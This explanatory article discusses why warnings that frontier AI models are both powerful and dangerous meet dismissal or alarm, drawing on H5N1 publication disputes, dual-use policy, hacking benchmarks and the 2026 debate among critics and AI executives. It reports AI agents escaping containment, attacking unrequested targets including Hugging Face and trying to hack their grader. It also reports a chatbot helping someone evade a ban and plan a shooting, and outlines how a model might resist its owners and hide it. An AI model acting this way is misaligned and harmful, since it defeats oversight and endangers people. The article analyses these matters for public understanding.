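# Calling frontier AI models both powerful and dangerous: why the message meets dismissal or alarm

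## What it means to call a model both capable and dangerous

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers, researchers and government officials often describe such models as highly capable and therefore dangerous. OpenAI described GPT-2, an early text generator, this way in 2019, and Anthropic did the same in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model skilled at breaking into software. Audiences tend to accept only one part of this claim. Some dismiss the danger as salesmanship, and others take the warning to mean that catastrophe is near.

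One skill, finding flaws in software, shows how a model's capability and danger are connected. Suppose a program asks for a user's name and sets aside memory for 64 characters, but its author forgot to check the input's length. A person or an AI model reading the code notices the missing check and tests it by sending a name 500 characters long. The program crashes, and the finder now knows where the flaw is and which input triggers it.

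Up to this point the defender and the attacker have done the same work. The defender then reports the flaw to the people who maintain the program. They add the check, confirm that the program now rejects the long name, and publish an update for users to install. The attacker tells nobody and keeps adjusting the input. The extra characters spill into neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can choose them so that the computer runs them as instructions. Security researchers call this arbitrary code execution, and they call the input that achieves it an exploit. The attacker then looks for machines that still run the faulty version and uses the exploit to take them over.

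Even after that, the work of attackers and defenders overlaps. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old code with the new, and machines remain vulnerable until their owners update them. Defenders also write exploits, since a demonstration is the quickest way to persuade a busy maintainer that a flaw is serious. It is therefore hard to teach a person or a model only the defensive skills.

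Dual-use knowledge or technology can be used for both good and harm. AI can cause harm in two ways. One is misuse, in which people use a model for bad ends, as when a thief asks it for an exploit. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system does harm by acting against the intentions of the people who run it. For example, its owner might assign it to test one network, and it might break into a stranger's. How much a particular model matters also depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. If the thief could already have bought the same exploit, the model adds little risk, even if the demonstration is frightening.

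### Dual use before AI

The term "dual-use" came to AI from older fields. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can, with more passes, enrich it for bombs, and in 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting countries, agreed on controls for dual-use equipment. Customs officers can stop a centrifuge at a border, but in biology the dangerous item may be a few paragraphs of method in a journal.

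The Los Angeles Times' *Studies of deadly H5N1 bird flu mutations test scientific ethics* traced the argument over publishing such methods to the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. In 2005 Bruce Alberts, later the editor of *Science*, published a paper on how terrorists might poison the American milk supply with botulinum toxin, although many people in the US government urged him not to. According to CIDRAP's *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012), he would have consulted the new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on such questions, but it had not yet met.

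The board faced a major test in 2011, after two laboratories had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use to study transmission. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The natural virus had killed nearly 60% of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from one person to another. Knowing which mutations would make it spread more easily between people could help health officials watch for a pandemic, but it could also help someone start one.

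Fouchier at first described his virus in strong terms. *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen, 2012) quotes him calling it "as efficiently transmitted as the seasonal virus" at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and telling *Science* that November that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." *New Scientist* reported that ferrets in separate cages caught the virus and died, and ABC News later reported that it had killed 40 out of 40. Kawaoka would not talk to reporters, and many news stories left him out, as Enserink noted in *Two rivals, two strategies* in January 2012. By then the board had unanimously recommended that the journals withhold key details of both papers.

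On December 21, a day after the recommendation became news, Fouchier told AFP, in *Killer flu virus threat over-hyped* (2011), that the threat was "not as big as everybody thinks", because recreating the virus would take a large, highly skilled team and special facilities. On February 29, 2012, at a public meeting in Washington, he went much further, saying the virus itself was milder than people believed. Cohen reports that Fouchier's team had put the virus into the noses of four ferrets, and three of the four ferrets in a neighbouring cage caught it through the air. In a second round, both exposed ferrets caught it. In another experiment, one of eight ferrets infected through the nose fell severely ill and none died. Six that received very high doses directly into the lungs did die. None of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air became severely ill.

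CIDRAP quotes Fouchier as saying, "If anything, our data suggests that this virus spreads poorly." That is an odd conclusion to draw from five infections out of six, though the sample is tiny and Fouchier added that the virus grew more slowly, and to lower levels, than seasonal flu.

In *Science versus Spin*, the risk communication adviser Sandman (2012) compared Fouchier's successive statements and concluded that Fouchier had stressed the danger while he wanted attention for his work and played it down once attention threatened publication. Sandman concedes that he is inferring the motive. Fouchier said that many press quotations were wrong and that his original manuscript had always described the airborne infections as mild. Michael Imperiale, a board member who had read that manuscript, remembered the opposite. Outsiders never saw it, so the dispute about lethality remains unresolved.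 The case against Fouchier is stronger on transmission, because his own institution had announced in November that the virus "can easily be rapidly spread through the air."

In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The Dutch government still held Fouchier's paper back for a time under export-control law, as CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) describes. Those rules had been written for goods, not texts. *Science* published the paper in June.

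Another of Sandman's observations bears directly on AI. Some supporters of publication argued that H5N1 was not especially dangerous, so nobody needed to worry much about accidents or terrorists. They also argued that the papers had to be published because they might prevent a horrific H5N1 pandemic. Sandman calls these claims incompatible, which is slightly too strong, because a weak laboratory strain could still show how a terrible natural one might arise. But a speaker who downplays the virus to calm people and also stresses its danger to justify the work should explain to them how both claims can be true.

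### From viruses to models

The term "dual-use" had entered American AI policy by October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and applies across a wide range of contexts. The model must also show high performance, or be easily modified to show it, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws; and evading human control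 through deception or obfuscation.

The weapons and cyberattacks are mainly risks of misuse, while the evasion of control is a loss-of-control risk. The definition depends on what a model can do, so a model could meet it without having caused any harm. A model with safeguards could also meet it, presumably because users might get around them. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and later US policy took other forms.

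China made the same distinction in October 2026, when it proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware but only to restrict exports of AI tools that help people discover vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The difference makes sense because every software company has a legitimate reason to look for flaws in its own code, while few customers have one to mutate malware.

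### The logic of the double claim

Danger of the kind at issue presupposes capability. A model that cannot write a working exploit cannot hand one to a thief, so anyone who doubts the skill has no reason to fear its use. (Weak models do harm as well, by blundering: a bad medical chatbot may recommend the wrong dose. That is a danger of incompetence, and the double claim is not about it.)

The probability that a model causes serious harm through a particular skill is the chance that it has the skill multiplied by the chance of serious harm if it does. In an invented example, one listener is 90% sure of the skill and thinks harm is 20% likely given the skill, which makes the danger 18%. A second listener agrees on the 20% but is only 30% sure of the skill, and arrives at 6%. A third is 90% sure of the skill but trusts in good defences, puts the chance of harm at 5%, and arrives at 4.5%. The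 second and third listeners are about equally calm, but they will respond to quite different evidence. A live demonstration of the model breaking into a computer ought to shake the second listener, but the third already believed that the model could do this.

A capable model may still be harmless, because danger also depends on who has access to it, what they intend, and how well the potential victims can defend themselves. A model that is excellent at finding flaws makes software safer if it is used by a few dozen maintainers who repair what it finds. A weaker model that anybody can download may do more damage if hospitals run old programs that nobody updates. In loss of control, the danger depends on the system's own conduct instead of the user's intent, but access and defences still matter. Fouchier's reassurance in December, that few laboratories could recreate his virus, was about access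 and did not dispute what the virus could do, which he addressed in February.

A warning about what a model can do is also an advertisement for it. A company that announces that its model can break into widely used software also tells every security firm what the model might do for it, whether or not the company means to. The warning can serve the company's interest and still be true. People who notice that interest often treat it as a refutation, when it is instead a good reason to ask for better evidence.

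Dismissal means rejecting a warning without weighing its evidence, usually by calling it hype or self-interest. Reasoned doubt can lead to the same verdict, but only after weighing the evidence. In 2011, it would have been dismissal to say that Fouchier wanted headlines and that his virus was therefore no great threat, but reasoned doubt to ask how many ferrets had caught it and from what dose. Reassurances should be tested against the evidence too. When Fouchier suggested that past bouts of seasonal flu would protect most people from severe H5N1, Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, answered that no data supported this beyond the animal experiments.

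Alarmism means stating or reporting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. The claim about 40 dead ferrets fits that description if Fouchier's later account is right. Even so, when *Science* contacted seven members of the board after the February meeting, all of them said that the new information had not, at first sight, changed their views, because a dangerous virus could now travel through the air between mammals and nobody knew what might come of it. Neither laboratory's virus caused a pandemic, but that does not show that the worry was unreasonable, since a risk can be worth guarding against even if the harm never happens.

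### How far the two halves come apart

Measurements can help show whether a developer can remove a model's danger while keeping its capability, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published some in October 2026. Its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is open-weight, which means that anyone may download, run and alter its parameters. Moonshot cannot recall the files or monitor how people use them.

Moonshot saw the model's skill at exploiting flaws rise steadily during development. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the rise to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and receives a score. He concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, but the security tasks make that conclusion slightly too generous. Moonshot removed the security material from both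 stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each version received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results along with two points of comparison.

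| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, roughly a sixth of the 57 or so points it would otherwise have gained on its predecessor. Constantin also reports that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of general coding work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. The model was still very good at coding after Moonshot weakened one skill, though measuring how much the removal reduced its coding ability would require the other version's score on the same test. Much of the ability to exploit flaws seems to come with the ability to write and understand code, which is what customers want.

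The gap between general and offensive skill had been wider in the predecessor, Kimi K3. In July 2026, K3 nearly matched leading Western models on popular benchmarks, but a British government test found it far behind them at hacking, The Decoder reported. Such a gap can shrink within months as training continues.

Moonshot defended the release by arguing that it added little risk beyond that of existing models. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it argued that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that seldom get a security review. The argument about added risk has some force, since DeepSeek's model scored higher on the same test. It is weaker where Moonshot compares its model with closed ones, whose owners can monitor customers and cut them off. The baseline also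 shifts with each release, so if each developer measures itself against the latest one, every increase may look small even as scores climb from 33% to 81% in a little over three months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has since tried the released version on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 represented the best that closed models could do in June. By the autumn, a model that anyone can download had caught up, even without the security material in those two stages of its training.

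## The view that the warnings are advertising and a distraction

Critics of the AI industry have long suspected that its warnings serve its own interests. They had new reason to say so in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for slower development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms".

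Critics often conflate three arguments. The first is that companies exaggerate what their models can do. The second is that the fear, even if sincere, sells the product. The third is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Evidence that would settle one may have no bearing on the other two.

### Where "criti-hype" comes from

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype". He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a phrase Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). His complaint, as *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises it, was that critics often hype the technology they attack because doing so makes its dangers look bigger.

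Suppose a company advertises software that reads job applicants' emotions from their faces, and a critic warns that employers will now be able to spy on people's innermost feelings. The critic is hostile to the company but accepts its main claim, that the software works, and repeats it to readers who never saw the advertisement. An employer who wants to spy on feelings has now heard that it is possible from both the company and a critic with nothing to sell.

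Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, notes that scientists have repeatedly rejected the theory behind emotion recognition software, which holds that facial expressions correspond uniformly to inner states. Advocates who ask only whether such software is fair to everyone risk making it look legitimate, so Sharma wants them to ask first whether it can work at all. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, raised the same objection in 2019, describing the technology as "built on markedly shaky foundations".

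Vinsel wrote about criti-hype before ChatGPT existed. When people apply the term to warnings from AI companies, as Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* did in a podcast with him, the critic is also the seller, which strengthens the suspicion that the warnings are advertising. But the term fits only if the claims are inflated, because a critic who fears a technology that works as advertised is spreading a true claim. Calling a warning criti-hype therefore assumes that the model cannot do what its maker says, which needs separate evidence.

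### Exaggerated capability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, sums up the industry's method as "Scare, hype, release." In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he recalls that Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous to release and held private meetings in Washington, and that its valuation then rose sharply. Two months later the company added guardrails and sold the model to anyone who would pay. He sees the same pattern in 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later went to Anthropic, co-wrote that announcement.

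This argument relies on the companies' pattern of conduct, which shows that their restraint was brief. But a brief delay would also make sense if the danger were real but temporary, for instance because the owners of faulty software needed time to install updates. To tell whether the danger was real, one has to know what the model could do. The UK AI Security Institute's results for Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are already evidence against the view that such models cannot hack.

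Other sceptics point to disappointing results at work. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) cites a study in which developers expected AI tools to speed up their coding by 24% but took 19% longer with them. The tools dated from early 2025, so the study is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

Seymour's objection, which does not depend on any benchmark, is to the fear of loss of control. Roughly, the fear is that a system may pick up an unintended goal in training. Because staying switched on helps with almost any goal, the system would then have a reason to resist its owners and hide its resistance. Seymour replies that a language model is a fixed function with no more inner goals than a thermostat. Researchers ascribe goals to it because this helps them predict its output, but he argues that they then mistake these goals for real causes that can produce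 further goals.

He is right that the word "goal" often implies more than anyone has justified, but the danger does not depend on the word. A thermostat with a broken sensor can overheat a house without wanting anything. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes AI agents from leading companies that got out of the closed environments meant to contain them and hacked outside websites. Those intrusions matter to the websites' owners whether or not the agents had an inner life.

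Luccioni and LaCroix draw a different lesson from one such case, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents turned a company's security failure into a story about unpredictable machines. This is a fair complaint about who should take the blame, but it assumes that the agents did get in.

### Sincere fear that still sells

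Coxon insisted in his resignation post that his warning was "not a marketing stunt." Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks such warnings help sell AI whether "intentional or not." In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". His reasoning is that AI companies spend enormous sums before they have a proven way to earn them back, so they need investors to believe that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. Customers may reason, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails".

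The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* had already argued in May 2026 that Anthropic regularly warns of AI's dangers and then raises tens of billions of dollars. Seymour, who does not doubt the good faith of people like Coxon, explains how the same belief can produce both the warning and the fundraising. People who think somebody will build a dangerous technology anyway may conclude that conscientious people should build it first, which takes a great deal of money.

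Serazio's own research complicates this view a little. He studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. When companies advertise to the general public, they evidently prefer to show AI doing everyday tasks, such as organising a book club. If fear does help sell AI, it probably works better on investors and governments than on households.

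Luccioni and LaCroix take the sales argument further with the sociologist Stanley Cohen's idea of a "moral panic". In Cohen's account, the media exaggerate a minor incident, and public figures condemn a group, usually a marginal one, as a threat to society's values. Experts then offer diagnoses, and the authorities bring in controls that often outlast the panic. Luccioni and LaCroix think the panic over AI is inverted, because its main promoters are the executives, chief scientists and investors of AI companies, and its target is an imagined version of their own product. They write that this alarm "implicitly certifies" the product's "immense power".

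But a moral panic is by definition out of proportion to the harm, so anyone who uses the term assumes the danger is exaggerated. Serazio's argument is more careful because it would hold even if the danger were as large as Coxon believes.

The usual rebuttal also fails to refute Serazio's argument. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the hype and distraction stories, along with a separate one about regulatory capture (an industry shaping rules to serve its own interests). One of his reasons, that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, is a good answer to anyone who alleges a plot, but Serazio does not allege one.

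A company's motive to sell can make its warning worthless as evidence, but it gives a listener no reason to think danger less likely than before the warning. Suppose a listener thinks it 20% likely that a new model is dangerous, and its maker then issues a warning. If the company would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, the listener should move up to about 43%. If it would warn about 90% of both kinds because warnings sell, the listener should stay at 20%.

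### Harm that is already happening

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the September warnings had once again put existential risk ahead of risks "that exist today". She gave military AI as an example, saying "these systems are already used to kill people". The ABC News report also lists mass surveillance, hacking incidents and the environmental effects of data centres as subjects the companies would find less comfortable.

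Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, has made this argument most insistently. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026), he called the idea that AI might decide to wipe out humanity "a mix of science fiction and delusion" and "a very effective way to distract from the real harms". Some of the harms he means come from electricity use. Companies that could not connect new data centres to the local grid have used on-site gas plants instead, and they have abandoned the climate targets they advertised around 2020.

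Luccioni and LaCroix cite an estimate that replacing Google's 13.7 billion daily searches with searches by AI agents would take 200 gigawatts, nearly half the average load of the US grid. That is about 350 watt-hours per search, enough to run a laptop for several hours, so the total depends heavily on how much work each search is assumed to involve. The gas plants are better evidence because companies have built them.

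Marx (2026), in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, dwells on a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker killed eight people, six of them at a school. Citing the *Wall Street Journal* and *Mother Jones*, Marx writes that OpenAI had earlier banned the attacker's account over violent scenarios and that its leaders decided not to alert the authorities. The attacker opened a second account, and over the next eight months ChatGPT gave advice on avoiding another ban and helped plan the shooting. OpenAI now faces dozens of lawsuits.

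### Too weak or already deadly?

Marx also writes that talk of extinction makes the companies' products "appear far more capable than they are in practice", and in the same sentence that it distracts from the products' "tangible harms". The exaggeration argument and the distraction argument pull against each other here. A chatbot that helps someone plan a massacre for eight months is capable enough to be dangerous, whatever its faults at other tasks. (How much it added to what the attacker could have done alone is a question of marginal risk, and critics of present harms have to answer it just as the companies do.)

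One way to reconcile the two is to say that AI does harm because people overrate it. Branko Marcetic's Jacobin article *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerated claims have encouraged armies and hospitals to use systems that are not ready, and that people who do not know the technology tend to accept its output even when it is wrong. For example, an officer who trusts an oversold targeting system can strike the wrong house and kill a family. This danger comes from the system's incompetence, whereas the claim that frontier models are both powerful and dangerous concerns harm from their capabilities.

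Another way is to say which system one means. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that "AI" covers chatbots, recommendation software, military systems and machines that do not exist yet. A critic can consistently think that chatbots are overrated and that surveillance software works all too well. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a system kills through error, the army should test it and perhaps refuse to buy it, but better tests will not help if it kills accurately, and somebody has to restrict its use.

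### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Opinion writers seldom spell out the distraction argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from articles and interviews. In slightly shortened form it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It leads technology executives to dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation. It leads AI companies to steer public discussion towards future risks. And it leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on AI that may come later.
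2. If such talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with the harm that AI does today.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The first premise is entirely empirical, because it depends on whether each effect occurs and whether talk of existential risk causes it. The second is mostly empirical, because it depends on whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to another. However, how large a loss counts as a distraction is partly a matter of definition.

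Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this view. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who played risks down. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. In 2024, Google's chief executive publicly called his company's biased image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, which suggests he does not want to talk only about the distant future.

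Their evidence stops in 2024, and one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. By September 2026 the premise about steering looked much stronger, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had described catastrophes in essays, posts and speeches to the United Nations. The evidence for the premise about self-regulation looked mixed. Both men asked for regulation and independent testing, but experts told the Associated Press that the companies also seemed to be setting the terms of their own safety rules.

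On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues cite 2023 research that found interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while worry about extinction rose. This is weaker evidence against distraction than it looks, because interest in present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues do concede that the two concerns can compete. For example, a developer worried about bias may want to spend money cleaning the training data, while someone worried about extinction may think that useless.

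The reconstruction also leaves out a premise that most people who make the argument need, which is that present harms deserve attention more than the predicted danger does. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%. If he is right, the expected loss is more than 800 million lives, and it is hard to call talk about it a distraction. Lennard's argument doesn't depend on what the executives believe, but it does depend on the facts about the danger. It needs either the exaggeration argument, to show that the danger is small, or a separate case that talking about the danger does nothing to reduce it.

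Some on the left think the hype and the risk are both real. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips criticises fellow leftists who dismiss the warnings as criti-hype, and wants unions and state regulation to confront the dangers together.

### Money, expertise and regulators' time

Another version of the distraction argument concerns institutions. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats this as evidence against the idea that individuals are easily distracted, but leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A reader can worry about both kinds of harm, but a regulator's employee who spends a month testing whether a model resists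 being switched off cannot spend that month inspecting a police force's face recognition.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects to the framing of the warnings more than to the probabilities they give, and his main concern is who counts as an expert. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the interviewer replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks that the industry has set the terms of debate for years, and that journalists assume the people who build the technology know best. Hinton is an awkward example, since he left Google in order to speak freely, but the point about expertise holds even when the experts are honest. For example, a hearing on AI whose four witnesses all build models may include nobody who knows much about power grids or policing.

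NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which Vinsel complains that academics who publicly denounce technology's harms often study whatever new technology is most hyped, even before many people use it. The complaint is about hype in general, and talk of extinction is at most one source of that hype.

The record on emotion recognition offers a rough test of the institutional version of the distraction argument. Sharma found only one substantive discussion of the technology in the US Congress between a January 2020 hearing and 2024. President Biden's 2023 order did not mention it either. The order did address bias, fraud and lost jobs, which Swoboda and colleagues cite as a sign that present harms were still getting attention. Congress was neglecting emotion recognition well before the wave of extinction warnings in 2023, so those warnings can hardly be the main cause.

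The European Union tightened its rules on emotion recognition even as talk of extinction grew louder. Its first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, required little more than telling people about the technology. Civil society groups objected that the science was bad, and the final law of 2024 banned its use in workplaces and schools, though it exempted criminal investigations.

To show that warnings about extinction distract institutions from present harms, somebody would have to trace grants, staff or hearings that went to extinction and would otherwise have gone to those harms. This would be hard to show for energy use, which is getting political attention. Luccioni and LaCroix list temporary halts to data-centre construction in places from San Francisco to Thailand, and they describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues in the US midterm elections of November 2026,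 less than two months after the executives' warnings.

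## The view that the warnings are sincere and call for action

People who think the warnings are honest and roughly right disagree about what to do. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep building frontier models, with safeguards, outside testing and regulation. Others, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, think nobody should build a technology this dangerous now.

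### The developers' case

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development in an essay on September 12, 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him the same day, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins with the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

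Two developments nevertheless persuaded Amodei that companies should improve their models more slowly. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. He writes that this has sped up progress drastically since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The other is the intrusion into Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more skilful swarm that behaves just as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can misbehave in this way, but the timing and scale of the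 larger attack are his forecast.

Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators. Each frontier company would give them lasting access like that of its own employees, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not propose halting training. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because studying the weak models of the time to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes that an extra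 year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). On September 23, he and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Altman feared that people could lose control of the future to AI, and that AI could concentrate power in too few hands. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman argued no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control.

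Taken literally, Altman's standard would forbid training any frontier model, since nobody can show that the risk is zero. A company could meet the demand for a strong case, but much depends on who judges that case. Both companies had already said they should not be the only judges. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing and wanted the government to have the legal power to block dangerous releases. The same month, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

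### The case for not building it

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, made their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers make a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they do not understand what goes on inside it. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that this process will give a system drives that only roughly match its makers' intentions. They compare it to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants later invented sweeteners with no calories.

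While a system is weak, the mismatch causes minor problems that its owners can correct. A system far more capable than people could pursue its drives at their expense and prevent any correction, so its makers would get no second attempt. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that governments should agree to stop the race towards such systems, and should supervise the specialised chips that companies use to train them. Jacob Coxon also called for a pause when he resigned from Anthropic.

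In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He objects to comparing AI to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the chance depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

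Soares need not believe the chance is fixed either. He and Amodei disagree about how much difference care can make with present methods. If careful developers would fail almost as surely as careless ones, it matters little who builds the system. The Hugging Face incident fits both Amodei's view that developers can learn from such failures while the stakes are low and Soares's view that developers do not know what they are making.

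Amodei (2026) had earlier warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* against "doomerism", meaning treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. The first charge does not apply to Soares, whose prediction is conditional, as the "if" in his title shows. The second is more serious, because Soares's argument concerns systems that do not yet exist, and nobody can test its last and most important step beforehand. The same problem applies to any promise that careful development will work.

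Licensing lies between these positions. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed it to the council, noting that AI companies themselves admit catastrophic risks. Under a licensing law, the practical difference between Amodei and Soares would depend on what evidence the regulator demanded. The law would amount to a ban if no developer could supply that evidence.

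### "If you believe it, why build it?"

People who believe a technology might kill everyone would not usually offer to build it carefully. AI developers reply that someone else will build it anyway, with less care. Amodei writes that abstaining would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) cites Anthropic's earlier statement that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without bringing about the wider deliberation the world needs.

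Amodei also claims that a careful company makes its rivals more careful. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He admits that it works best for the company in the lead, although being in the lead also accelerates the field.

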